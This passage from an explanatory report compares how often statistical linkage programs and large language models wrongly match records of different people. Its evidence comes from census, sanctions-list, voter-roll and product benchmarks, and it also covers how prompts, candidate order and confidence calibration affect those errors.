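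In *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) adapted a method from protein research. They add invented records to the larger file, typically 10% of its size, and run the linkage as usual. Every link to an invented record is false. Suppose an agency adds 100,000 invented records to a file of a million, and the program links 10,000 of them. The file has ten times as many real records as invented ones, so the estimate is 100,000 false links among the real records. If the program made 575,000 links among the real records, the estimated false discovery rate is 17%.

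Robach and colleagues tested this on two surveys where they knew the true matches. The table compares it with adding up the probabilities from two statistical programs.

| Data and program | True false discovery rate | Estimate from summed probabilities | Estimate from invented records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian households, fastLink | 70% | 13% | 64% |
| Italian households, FlexRL | 42% | 32% | 43% |
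| Older Americans, fastLink | 49% | 35% | 63% |
| Older Americans, FlexRL | 10% | 29% | 8% |

The true rates are so high partly because the programs had no names to compare, only fields such as sex, birth year and region. The rate was lower when researchers had better fields, such as exact birth dates and postcodes, to link births to the same mother in a Dutch registry. They estimated that at most 1% of those links were false.

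The method works only if the invented records resemble real people who have no match, and if adding them barely changes how the program links the real records. It can fail badly in small files, where some estimated error rates exceeded 100%. Because the invented people are generated independently, they would not include the twin of someone in the other file, so the method probably undercounts false matches within families.

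In some of the 2026 tests, both methods also underestimated the share of false links. In Emilia-Romagna, with a stricter threshold, 16% of FlexRL's links were false, but the estimate was 10% using invented records and 2% using summed probabilities. On simulated data, 51% of the links made by a program called fedmatch were false, but both methods gave estimates of 10% or less, so the two can agree and still be wrong.

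### Measured error in historical censuses

Old census records are public, so researchers can inspect individual links. In *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?*, Bailey, Cole and colleagues (2020) tested widely used methods, including simple rules and statistical linkage. They linked birth certificates to the 1940 U.S. census and Union Army veterans to the 1900 census, then compared the results with links that trained reviewers had made by hand. The reviewers judged between 15% and 37% of the automated links to be wrong. Because reviewers also make mistakes, the researchers built an artificial dataset with known matches and found similar results.

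These methods could compare little beyond name, age and state of birth, and even those were unreliable. Census takers counted St. Louis twice in 1880, and nearly 46% of first names differed between the two counts. To handle misspellings, many researchers convert names to codes based on their sound. "Smith" and "Smyth" then match, but one version of a popular code also treats "John" and "James" as the same name. Such codes tended to increase both false and missed matches.

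Including more common names produced more true matches but many more false ones. Joseph Ferrie's 1996 method, on which many later ones build, avoided this problem by searching only for men with uncommon names, which ruled out names like John Smith. It linked 4,938 men, or 9% of the male population in the sample.

False links can also distort research findings. Bailey and colleagues used the linked records to estimate how strongly sons' incomes depend on their fathers'. A false link pairs a son with a stranger, which makes the connection look weaker. In this study, it looked up to 29% weaker. When the researchers removed the false links, the differences between the methods were small enough to be due to chance.

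In *Automated Linking of Historical Data*, Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2019) found that several automated methods had false positive rates below 5%, although methods with fewer false links also tended to find fewer true matches. This more optimistic result is compatible with that of Bailey and colleagues, who reported how common methods performed rather than how low the error can go with a suitable method.

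### A simulated census of 80 million people

Schnell and Weiand examined this trade-off in a simulation of Germany's planned 2031 census. They created an artificial population of 80,206,770 people, including families and twins, and drew from it a second register covering a quarter, half or three quarters of the people. They then added typing errors, outdated addresses and shortened names. They varied seven features, such as the available fields, the number of errors and the share of records with an ID number, to produce 1,458 scenarios. The program, which they set to avoid false matches, linked exact matches first and used statistical linkage, with Splink, for the rest.

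It largely succeeded. For a register covering half the population, the worst scenarios had no ID numbers, no updates and some duplicates. In these, the program made between 12,070 and 61,005 false links, depending on the fields and the number of errors. The highest count is roughly 2 false links per 100 billion pairs of different people, a rate thousands of times lower than in the million-record example. But the program also missed between about 960,000 and 4.9 million true matches. In the best scenarios, where 90% of records had an ID number, it made at most 3,319 false links and missed between about 53,000 and 732,000 true matches.

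These results may be better than a real census would produce, because they assume that ID numbers are always correct and that everyone in the second register belongs to the true population. A real register may include people who have left the country or were never in the population register, and any link to their records is false because they have no true match. The error rates are also uncertain. They come from a single study of young people in Hamburg schools, and the researchers multiplied them by 4, 8 or 16 to allow for errors building up over time.

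In one of the best scenarios, with a medium level of errors and only names, birth date and sex to compare, about 450,000 matches were missed. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take about 66 people a year, and Germany plans to use ten such registers.

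## How often do language models match the wrong records in tests?

*Can Foundation Models Wrangle Your Data?* (Narayan, Chami and colleagues, 2022) was the first test of a large language model on record linkage. The researchers gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, pairs of listings from online shops and similar sources and asked whether both described the same item. On one of the seven test collections, which pairs electronics listings from Walmart and Amazon, GPT-3 scored an F1 of 0.61 with only the question and 0.87 when the researchers added ten hand-picked examples. Ditto, a much smaller language model that needs training on thousands of labelled pairs, also scored 0.87. On software listings from Amazon and Google, GPT-3 scored only 0.64, compared with Ditto's 0.76.

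The paper reports only F1 scores for these tests, so it doesn't show how many of GPT-3's mistakes were false matches. Several later papers don't show this either.

### Shop listings and academic papers

Researchers call such collections of labelled pairs benchmarks. The product benchmarks contain titles, brands, model numbers and prices. The records in their hardest pairs differ in one detail, such as the width of a DYMO label tape (19 mm or 24 mm). The bibliographic benchmarks contain authors, titles, venues and years. A hard pair might be two papers by the same two authors with almost identical titles, one from a 1997 conference and the other from a journal in 2000. Pairs like these, whose records look alike but describe different entities, are called hard negatives.

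Peeters, Steiner and Bizer (2025), in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, tested six models on six benchmarks. When the models were given no examples, GPT-4 did best overall, with F1 scores from 0.76 for software listings to 0.98 for one of the two sets of academic papers. For two benchmarks, they also counted GPT-4's false and missed matches, which can be used to calculate the other measures.

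| | Walmart-Amazon products | DBLP-Scholar papers |
|---|---|---|
| True matches in the test | 193 | 250 |
| Non-matches in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False matches | 26 | 26 |
| Missed matches | 15 | 26 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 87% | 90% |
| False match rate | 2.6% | 2.6% |

About one in eight of GPT-4's product links was wrong. To save on fees, the researchers had cut the non-matches in the product test from 1,856 to 1,000 but kept all 193 true matches. At the same error rates, GPT-4 would have made about 48 false matches on the full set, and about one link in five would have been wrong (79% precision).

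A low F1 does not always mean many false matches. On a benchmark of deliberately similar product offers, GPT-4o's F1 ranged from 0.22 to 0.88 across ten wordings of the question. To score 0.22 on that test, the model must miss at least 40% of the true matches.

Zhang, Groth and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Dive Into Cross-Dataset Entity Matching*, tested how well matchers work on unfamiliar collections. They used eleven benchmarks, in which true matches made up between 9% and 32% of the pairs. A matcher could train on ten of them before being tested on the eleventh. GPT-4, which received no examples, averaged an F1 of 0.874, ranging from 0.63 for music to 0.98 for restaurants. A language model roughly a thousandth of GPT-4's estimated size averaged 0.875 after training on the other ten benchmarks. A simple rule that linked records whose text was more than 50% similar averaged 0.435. This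 study, too, compares matchers by F1 alone.

The number of false matches also depends on how alike the non-matching pairs are. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) tested a language model on 2,194 pairs of listings from two online shops, about half of them true matches. The model's precision was 99.9%, which works out to one false match, but it missed about 10% of the true matches. A rule that linked any two listings that shared at least a fifth of their words made only about six false matches. Such a crude rule could do so well only if most of the non-matching pairs were plainly different. Adding examples and advice about product codes to the model's instructions raised its false matches from one to about six and made it miss more true matches.

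In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on nine benchmarks, in 1,215 training runs. When the test records differed from the training records, the larger models sometimes had lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the matches they reported was false.

### Sanctions records

The OpenSanctions collection, which includes the records of the two men named Khalid Mehmood, is closer to the data that banks and agencies match. Smith and colleagues released 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. About 38% of the pairs compare two people, and 23% compare companies or other organisations.

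OpenSanctions' analysts labelled two thirds of the pairs between 2021 and 2025. They compared the two records side by side, checked public sources if the case was unclear, and marked the pair as the same or different. The remaining third are pairs of secondary records, such as entries stating that someone holds a political post. The database merges these automatically after an analyst merges the two people's records, and they all count as true matches.

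After blocking, most non-matches are hard negatives. On average they agree on 3.7 fields, compared with 4.7 for true matches. The typical record has only five fields filled in.

The researchers tested each matcher on a sample of 800 to about 10,000 pairs. The table shows results for matchers given no examples or tuned instructions. The false match rates are calculated from the confusion matrix, which counts right and wrong decisions for matching and non-matching pairs.

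| Matcher | False match rate | False discovery rate | True matches missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' statistical matcher | 62% | 15.5% | 0.6% | 0.913 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 49% | 13.2% | 0.6% | 0.927 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 0.941 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29% | 8.2% | 1.0% | 0.952 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13% | 3.8% | 0.7% | 0.978 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.6% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.985 |
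| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.6% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 0.945 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.990 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.9% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0.975 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 8.0% | 0.955 |

GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same F1 score, but Nano wrongly linked 29% of the non-matching pairs and Opus only 2.6%. Opus missed about ten true matches for every false match it made. A bank that wants to catch every sanctioned customer might prefer Nano, but Opus would be much less likely to wrongly link a customer to a sanctioned person with the same name.

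The statistical matcher's 62% is not a fair measure of what statistical linkage can do, because OpenSanctions deliberately set its threshold very low.

Smith and colleagues found that F1 rose from 0.92–0.94 for models of early 2023 to 0.98–0.99 for the best models of late 2025, but the false match rate did not improve correspondingly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, had the same false match rate as GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored higher because it missed fewer true matches. The rate for GPT-5.2 Pro is imprecise because it comes from about 10 false matches among fewer than 200 non-matching pairs. The real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 Pro has the lower false match rate.

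Better instructions greatly reduced false matches in some of the smaller models, even though F1 rose only slightly. The researchers had a program search for instructions that worked well on 200 practice pairs. With these instructions, Llama's false match rate fell from 37% to about 6%, while its F1 rose from 0.941 to 0.959. However, the share of true matches it missed rose from 1.3% to 6%.

### When true matches are rare

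About 77% of the OpenSanctions pairs are true matches. A program that answered "same" every time would have a precision of 77%, an F1 of 0.87 and a false match rate of 100%. Automatically merged pairs account for part of that 77%. If GPT-4o linked all of them correctly, leaving them out would raise its false discovery rate from 1.2% to about 2%. Its false match rate would stay at 3.9%, because those pairs are all true matches.

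In most real searches, a far smaller share of pairs are true matches than in the OpenSanctions test. Almost none of a bank's customers are on any sanctions list, so most of the pairs a name search returns are records of different people. The next table keeps each matcher's error rates from the test and changes only the share of pairs that are true matches.

| Share of pairs that are true matches | GPT-4o: false links | Claude Opus 4.5: false links | GPT-5 Nano: false links |
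|---|---|---|---|
| 77% (the benchmark) | 1.2% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 10% | 26% | 20% | 73% |
| 1% | 80% | 74% | 97% |

Among 10,000 record pairs that include 100 true matches, GPT-4o would find 99 of the true matches and make about 386 false ones. To keep false links to 5% of all links in this set, a matcher that finds nearly every true match could wrongly link only about 1 in 1,900 non-matching pairs, a rate roughly 75 times lower than GPT-4o's.

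The table assumes that all non-matching pairs are as hard to tell apart as those in the benchmark. In a wider search, many would be easier to distinguish. Even if nine in ten non-matches were too different for GPT-4o to link by mistake, about 28% of its links would still be false when 1 pair in 100 is a true match. An agency can measure its own rate of false links only by labelling a sample of the pairs its matcher compares.

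### Wrong labels and familiar records

When a matcher makes very few errors, mistakes in the labels can distort its measured error rate. Of 1,000 OpenSanctions pairs, analysts marked about 231 as different, and GPT-4o linked 9 of those. If the analysts had wrongly marked 2% of the 231, and GPT-4o had correctly linked those pairs, more than half of its apparent false matches would be the analysts' errors. Labeling mistakes can also hide false matches. If an analyst and a model both mistake two people for one, the test counts the match as correct.

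Some of the records may also have been in the models' training data. The older product benchmarks, including their answers, have been public for years. Zhang, Groth and their co-authors point out that nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can check whether those models were trained on the benchmarks. Most of OpenSanctions' sources are public too. OpenSanctions records when each entry was added, so researchers could test a model only on entries added after its training ended, but Smith and colleagues leave that test to future work.

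Even if a model hasn't memorised the answers, its training data may include information about the people on sanctions lists, many of whom appear in news reports and on Wikipedia. For example, the data may show that a minister and a company director are the same man. It is unlikely to include such information about benefit claimants, so the model's accuracy on sanctions records could overstate how well it would match claimants' records.

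### Searching for voters who are not in the file

Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested linkage on ordinary people. The programs had to find North Carolina voters from the 2023 roll among a million records from the 2025 roll, using first, middle and last names, any suffix such as "Jr", and birth year. All 2,000 voters in the main test had changed address. Dasanaike checked the links against the state's voter numbers, which the programs did not see.

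When every voter had a record to find, all the programs did well, with F1 scores of about 0.97. In a harder version of the test, Dasanaike replaced the true records of one voter in five with those of other people. About 400 searches then had no correct match, so any link a program returned for them was false.

Two of the programs, fastLink and Splink, use statistical linkage. fuzzylink uses GPT-5.2 to label selected pairs and learns from those labels how to score the rest. EnsembleLink, Dasanaike's own program, combines smaller language models with measures of spelling similarity. The simplest method scores how similar two names are, letter by letter.

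| Method | Searches for absent voters that returned a link | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| fuzzylink (GPT-5.2 labels) | 1.0% | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| fastLink (statistical) | 1.8% | 99.2% | 92.2% |
| Spelling similarity only | 4.5% | 98.0% | 93.9% |
| EnsembleLink (small language models) | 6.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% |
| Splink (statistical) | 8.8% | 97.3% | 93.4% |

About 4 of fuzzylink's links were false and about 7 of fastLink's, too small a difference to show that either is better. Splink made clearly more false links, about 35, even though it uses the same kind of statistical model as fastLink. Dasanaike chose the thresholds of all the programs except fuzzylink to give the highest F1 on a separate set of voters. A stricter threshold would have reduced Splink's false links but also lost some true ones. One program with language models came first and another came fourth, so the kind of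 method is a poor guide to the error rate on these records.

These percentages are shares of searches, so they cannot be compared with the false match rates for sanctions records. Each search covered a million records, so four false links in 400 searches is 1 per 100 million pairs, and nearly all of those pairs were plainly different people.

Precision stayed above 97% because four in five voters had a true match. If only one in ten had a true match, the same error rates would make about 9% of fuzzylink's links false, 15% of fastLink's and 46% of Splink's. If only one in 100 did, about half of fuzzylink's links would be false. If police checked every visitor to a building against a list of wanted people, no more than one in 100 visitors would have a true match.

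fuzzylink's low error rate also depends on GPT-5.2 labelling pairs from the files being linked. Dasanaike ran it a second way, letting it learn from one group of voters and then link another group without new labels. Its F1 fell from 0.969 to 0.943, below both statistical programs. An agency that bought a matcher trained on another agency's records might see a similar drop.

### Names written in other scripts

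The programs' results differed much more on another set of records. Dasanaike took names of people, organisations and places in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish and had each program look for the English form in a list of 10,000. For example, the correct match for the Russian name Мириманов, Виль Борисович is "Vil Mirimanov". The list included names alphabetically close to the right one, and again one name in five had no true match.

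| Method | Searches for absent names that returned a link | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| fuzzylink (GPT-5.2 labels) | 28.9% | 72.8% | 57.7% |
| EnsembleLink (small language models) | 33.6% | 80.4% | 66.4% |
| Conversion to Latin letters, then spelling similarity | 42.6% | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| Splink (statistical) | 88.2% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| fastLink (statistical) | 88.4% | 7.7% | 4.2% |

The language-model programs did far better than the others, but more than a quarter of fuzzylink's links were still wrong. A name alone often doesn't give a person or a program enough information to identify the right record. With place names, some of which came with a country and region, fuzzylink returned a link in only 14% of the searches that had no right answer.

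The figure for the statistical programs is 88% because they compare spellings, and a name in Cyrillic shares almost no letters with its English form. The thresholds that gave the highest F1 were therefore so low that the programs linked names nearly at random. With a threshold of 50% probability, they linked almost nothing. An agency that ran them on untranslated names would probably notice that they had failed, whereas a list of links that is 73% right looks usable.

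The OpenSanctions test provides little evidence about this problem, because only 3.8% of its pairs have one record in Latin letters and the other in a different script. Smith and colleagues did find that the language models' errors were concentrated in these pairs, and that most of those errors were true matches the models missed.

### Which records suit which method

Statistical linkage is still a strong choice when both files hold several well-recorded fields in the same format. It needs no labelled pairs, and the agency can run it on its own computers. In the North Carolina test, statistical linkage found nearly as many true matches as the language-model programs, and fastLink made about as few false matches as fuzzylink.

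Dasanaike also altered voter records in one way at a time to see which differences each kind of program could handle. The programs scored similarly on records with light spelling errors, missing values or dropped middle names. With nicknames, such as Bob for Robert, fastLink and Splink scored four to six F1 points higher than EnsembleLink. But only EnsembleLink could link records when the first name and surname were swapped or the name was in Cyrillic. The programs' results were closer when they could also compare city, postcode and street.

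Language models have the clearest advantage with long or irregular text. Dasanaike tested the programs on tables of computer products with up to 20 descriptive fields, where some products appeared in only one table. In one of these tests, fuzzylink wrongly matched 8% of these products, while fastLink and Splink wrongly matched more than half. EnsembleLink did no better than the statistical programs, at 53%. The ability to recognise product descriptions seems to have come from GPT-5.2, and smaller models lacked it.

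A small language model trained on thousands of labelled pairs from an agency's own files can equal a large one at a fraction of the cost, but it may fail badly on other data. Peeters and colleagues trained Ditto, a small model, on each of five benchmarks in turn and then tested it on unseen product offers. Its F1 was between 0.29 and 0.49, compared with 0.85 after training on similar offers. GPT-4 scored 0.90 with no training pairs.

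The linkage results here only cover models up to late 2025. Even Dasanaike's paper, dated October 2026, used GPT-5.2 to link records. It tested newer models only on guessing people's ethnicity from their names, where GPT-6 Luna scored slightly below the much older GPT-4o. Newer models may well link records more accurately, but their later release dates alone are not enough to show that they do.

Tests on real welfare or police records are even scarcer, and none of the studies described here uses such records. Privacy is one obstacle. For example, fuzzylink sends the text of candidate pairs to a commercial company, and Dasanaike warns researchers to check that their data agreements allow this. Voter rolls are the nearest substitute, but they list adults who registered under their own names, usually with a correct birth year. An arrest record may contain a false name, and a benefit file may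 include twins, or a father and son with the same name at one address. It is unknown how often a language model would confuse such people.

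## Why do models accept false matches, and does their confidence give warning?

All the language models in the OpenSanctions test received the same instructions, yet the share of non-matching pairs they wrongly linked ranged from 2.6% to 49%, so the instructions can't be the whole cause of false matches. But a model could follow them exactly and still link the records of two different people.

### When "same" is the default answer

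Smith and colleagues made "same" the default answer unless two records conflicted, and wrote in their prompt that "absence of data is NOT evidence of difference".

Suppose one file has a John Smith in Leeds, born on 4 March 1981, and another has a John Smith in Leeds with no birth date. Nothing conflicts, so the rule gives "same". But the classical score gives only about a 4% chance of a match, if the files are those in the earlier example, with a million records each and 500,000 people in common. Agreement on the first name multiplies the odds of a match by 47.5, and agreement on the common surname by 95. Agreement on the city multiplies them by 18, if 5% of the people live in Leeds and the city agrees in 90% of true matches.

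It is so low because about ten people in the second file would share all three details with the first John Smith by chance. If the file held ten such records, all without a birth date, a model that followed the rule exactly would link him to all of them, and at least nine of those links would be false.

This is a calculation. The nearest measurement comes from the same study's search for better instructions, which produced a shorter prompt for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The new prompt still told the model to answer "same" if there was no conflict, but it no longer stressed that "same" was the default or that missing data proved nothing. The model's false match rate fell from 13% to about 5%, while the share of true matches it missed rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. The new prompt also had the model write its reasoning before its answer instead of after it, so the test can't show how much the default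 itself contributed.

A default of "same" does less harm if it only leads to a human check. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested three open models on alerts about invented bank customers, some modelled on people on the British and EU sanctions lists. The models could dismiss an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else. Otherwise they had to refer it to an investigator, so a wrong "same" took up staff time but did not merge anyone's records. The models referred between 0.4% and 12.5% of the innocent customers who had triggered an alert.

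However, all those innocent customers had a conflicting birth date or a different family name. Huyut left out 72 customers whose records gave no grounds for clearing them. A model that defaults to answering "same" would produce the most false matches in those cases.

### Do missing fields lead to false matches?

When a record has few details, a model has little evidence for rejecting a false match. *Entity Resolution in Practice* illustrates this with two groups of restaurant records, one for Portland and one for Seattle, and a sparse record with a similar name. No filled-in field in the sparse record conflicts with either group, so according to the paper, most matchers will probably link it to both, although at least one link must be false. The paper proposes requiring higher confidence to link records with few fields.

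But models do not always accept matches between sparse records. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on French companies that had won public contracts, and checked the answers against official company numbers that the models did not see. The records contained only a name, a city and a postcode. The prompt explained what counted as the same company but set no default answer. When the models compared a company with one record of another company with a similar name, they wrongly accepted 0.4% to 15.4% of the pairs. They also found only 3% to 43% of the true matches, so most of the models usually answered "no" when they had little information.

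Fuller records did not prevent false matches either. Han and colleagues repeated the test with Czech and Bulgarian companies whose records included a full street address. The models wrongly accepted between 42% and 57% of the pairs with very similar names, compared with at most 19% among the French companies. This shows that the number of filled-in fields is a poor predictor of errors. It doesn't show that addresses caused the mistakes, because the Czech and Bulgarian test had only 60 such pairs and the two collections differ in more than their fields.

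Missing fields may make a model more likely to accept a false match, but this is still a conjecture because none of the studies described here ran the clearest experiment. That would be to take one set of pairs describing different people, blank out the fields one at a time, and count the false matches.

### What two records cannot show

Two records alone don't show how common a name is in the files, how many other records the search considered, or how often each field contains mistakes. Classical programs estimate these quantities and use them to calculate the score, but the OpenSanctions prompt included none of them.

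A language model has probably learned from its training text that Smith is a common surname, but the strength of a match depends on how common the name is among the people in the files. Sharing the name "Khalid Mehmood" is much weaker evidence of a match in a Pakistani database than in a Norwegian one. It is plausible that giving a model name frequencies would prevent false matches, but this is untested, since none of the experiments described here did so.

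The effect of the number of candidates is easier to calculate. *CVPL* (2026), a paper on the risk that someone could re-identify people in protected data, gives the formula:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − a)^m

If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among m non-matching records is 1 − (1 − a)^m, where a is the chance of wrongly accepting any one of them. GPT-4o wrongly linked 3.9% of the non-matching pairs in the OpenSanctions test. At that rate, if a search returned ten equally hard candidates, none of them the right person, the chance of at least one false match would be about 33%. A model that sees one pair at a time has no information about how many candidates came before, so it can't become stricter as they accumulate.

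Statistical linkage can take the other candidates into account. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) describes a method that starts from Splink's match weights and divides 100% among the candidates and the possibility that none of them matches. In the Leeds example, each of the ten John Smiths would get about 4%, and "no match" would get about 59%. A reviewer would see that the file doesn't identify the right man.

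Huyut's experiment did give the models some information about how reliable a field is. Under the bank's policy, certain small differences in birth dates, such as a swapped day and month, were not conflicts. Two of the models missed about as many listed people with these differences as without them. The third, deepseek-v4.1-flash, sometimes treated the differences as conflicts despite the policy. It missed 20 of 559 people whose dates differed slightly, but only one of 558 whose dates agreed.

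Those mistakes were missed matches. False matches are also possible when a database contains many placeholder dates, such as 1 January for people whose birthday is unknown. A model without information about the placeholder may treat a shared date as strong evidence that two records match. None of these studies tested this.

### Wording, order and "none of the above"

Changes to a prompt that add no evidence about the two records can still change the answer. When Han and colleagues reworded their instructions, two of the six models accepted almost no records, whether or not they matched. In a test where the models compared each new record with 16 records of one company, the researchers also told them to check for evidence of a different company before answering. This warning raised the false match rate of two models, so an agency can't assume that asking a model to be cautious will make it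 more cautious.

The script used for names can have a similar effect. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 601 pairs of names in Marathi, an Indian language. The model recognised 35.1% of the same-person pairs in Latin letters, but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the usual script for Marathi. It rejected almost all the different-person pairs in both scripts. According to Huyut's account of this work, much of the gap came from a misplaced threshold between "yes" and "no", which made the model miss matches. A threshold misplaced in the other direction would make it accept false ones.

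Accuracy also depends on whether the model judges each pair separately or chooses from a list. Wang and colleagues gave models ten candidates for each record, and a quarter of the records had no true match. Some small chat models, including Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, made many false matches when they judged each pair alone. GPT-4o Mini's average F1 rose from 0.68 for separate pairs to 0.82 when it chose from the list. Adding six solved examples to the separate-pair prompt raised its F1 to 0.78, which means much of the gain was possible without showing the model the rival candidates. Choosing from a list also limits the model to one link per record, whereas separate questions could produce ten.

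When a model chooses a match from a list, the order of the candidates can affect its choice. *CaRL-EM* (2026) measured this on seven test collections by placing the true match at each of ten positions and shuffling the other candidates. Models that chose from a list did notably worse when the true match was second, and their scores varied at other positions too. Models that judged each pair separately were less sensitive to order. A model that picks the wrong candidate because of its position both accepts a false match and misses the true one.

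The effect may be greater in long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), a study of general decision tasks, models increasingly favoured early options as the list grew, although the right answers were evenly spread. Reversing the numbering indicated that the options' order mattered more than their number labels. The same may happen with long lists of personal records, but this is conjecture.

A "none of the above" option lets a model reject the whole list. *LELA* (2026) tested the position of this option in a related task, linking names in a text to entries in a reference database. Putting it first slightly improved accuracy when no entry was right and slightly reduced it otherwise, but neither difference was significant. Because the model always had the option, the experiment doesn't show how many false matches it prevents.

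### What counts as confidence

One way to measure a language model's confidence is to read the probabilities it calculates for its next token, which is a word or part of a word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.18, the confidence in a match is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.80. Users of many commercial models cannot see these probabilities. Wang and colleagues say that the probabilities of short answers are often misleading in open chat models, whose developers trained them to reply at length.

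The user can also ask the model to state its confidence, for instance as a percentage. This works with any model, but the model generates the percentage as part of its text, so it may not match the token probabilities.

The user can also ask the model the same question several times and count the answers. If nine out of ten are "same", the confidence is 90%. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) notes that this approach is effective but takes a lot of computation, while probabilities from a single answer can be too high when the answer is wrong.

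*When Do LLMs Actually Help?* cites an earlier study in which no model, including GPT-4, gave fully consistent answers across two identical runs. Repeating a prompt can expose this instability, but not an error that occurs in every run. If the prompt makes "same" the default and both records are sparse, the same conditions favor accepting the match every time, so ten identical answers may all be wrong.

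### How well does confidence match the truth?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence equals the actual frequency of being right. Among pairs to which it gives a 90% chance of matching, 90% should be true matches. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group the pairs by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and truth in each group, and average the gaps according to group size:

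expected calibration error = sum of (share of pairs in the group × gap in the group)

Suppose a model compares 1,000 pairs and gives only two levels of confidence.

| Stated chance of a match | Pairs | True matches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9 (1%) | 0 |
| 99% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 0.19 |

The expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019. It is small because the average includes many easy non-matches. Among the links the model is confident about, one in five is false, while its stated confidence implies one in a hundred.

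Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, measured this error on six collections of products, academic papers, songs and companies. They reported values from 0.0043 to 0.0552, although their table includes a value of 0.0041. They tested RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, which they trained on labelled pairs. RoBERTa outputs a probability instead of writing an answer, so the results do not carry over to the large models that agencies now use.

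RoBERTa was slightly overconfident on the whole, and nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. On one product collection, its expected calibration error was 0.0193, about the same as in the example. But the largest gap in any group of pairs averaged 0.93 out of a possible 1. That group contained few pairs, so it barely affected the expected calibration error.

Temperature scaling, the best of the three remedies tested, divides the model's raw score by a constant chosen on labelled data. For example, a raw score of 6 corresponds to a probability of 99.8%, and dividing it by 2 lowers the probability to 95.3%. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error by up to 23.83%, from 0.0193 to 0.0147 on the product collection. It cannot correct a false match accepted at the usual 50% threshold, because a probability above 50% stays above 50%. It helps only if someone uses the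 probability itself, for example to set a stricter threshold or to send doubtful pairs to a reviewer.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful score. As Kamsteeg and colleagues point out, if half the pairs in a test were matches, a model that answered "50%" every time would have an error of zero. Its answers wouldn't help anyone decide which links to check.

A model's confidence can also mislead when true matches become rarer, as can a classical score whose prior comes from other files. About 25% of the pairs in the company collection were true matches. If a model were perfectly calibrated on that collection, the evidence behind a score of 99% would imply only about a 23% chance of a match in a search where 1 pair in 1,000 is a true match.

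### High confidence in false matches

Han and colleagues measured token probabilities in newer generative models. For each French company, they took the most similar of 16 records belonging to a different company and had the model compare just those two records. The table shows how often the model put the chance of a match above 99%.

| Model | Share of non-matching companies with confidence above 99% |
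|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 1.5% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.0% |

These pairs were difficult. In about 18% of cases, the company had exactly the same displayed name as one of the 16 records, but usually a different city or postcode. A different city doesn't rule out a match, because branches of one company counted as the same. A careful reviewer might well have thought a match likely, but the records did not justify near-certainty.

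The models' scores also ranked pairs poorly. When the models saw one record of a company, a true match scored higher than a similarly named non-match only about 70% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the Czech and Bulgarian records, which had full addresses, the figure was 91% to 93%. A reviewer looking for suspicious links would therefore have got much less help from the scores with the sparse records, where the need was greater.

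Commercial models were harder to assess because Han and colleagues could not obtain their token probabilities, so they asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each question three times and took the majority answer. Of 200 similarly named companies, Sonnet wrongly accepted one and Haiku none. But Sonnet found only 11% of the true matches and Haiku none, so both were answering "no" almost every time. When Sonnet could reason before answering, its false match rate rose from 0.5% to 4.5%. The single-record test produced too few false matches to show whether unanimous answers reliably indicate a true match. Confidence can also rise when a model sees more records from the same cluster.

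*Beyond coauthorship* (2026) includes a small test of models' stated confidence when matching people's records. Two Claude models judged 372 borderline pairs of author names in transport research and could answer "same", "different" or "unsure". Both answered "unsure" for 96 pairs and "same" with a confidence of at least 0.8 for only seven. A manual check confirmed six of those seven matches.

The seventh pair was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two different people. The researchers think the models relied on their shared co-authors and overlooked the different first names. They did not test this explanation, which they could have done by removing the co-authors. Seven pairs with one error are too few to estimate an error rate, but the error shows that two models can both be confident in the same false match.

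Statistical linkage can be overconfident too, as fastLink was on the Italian household survey. *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* (2026) may show a milder case in its statistical linkage of North Carolina voter records. There, 99.5% of links were correct at a minimum match weight of 10, and 99.8% were correct at minimums of 20 and 25. If these weights include the prior and use the usual scale, a weight of 20 should mean less than one error in a million links, but the actual rate was about two in a thousand. Raising the minimum from 20 to 25 cut the share of people matched from 51% to 27% without measurably improving accuracy.

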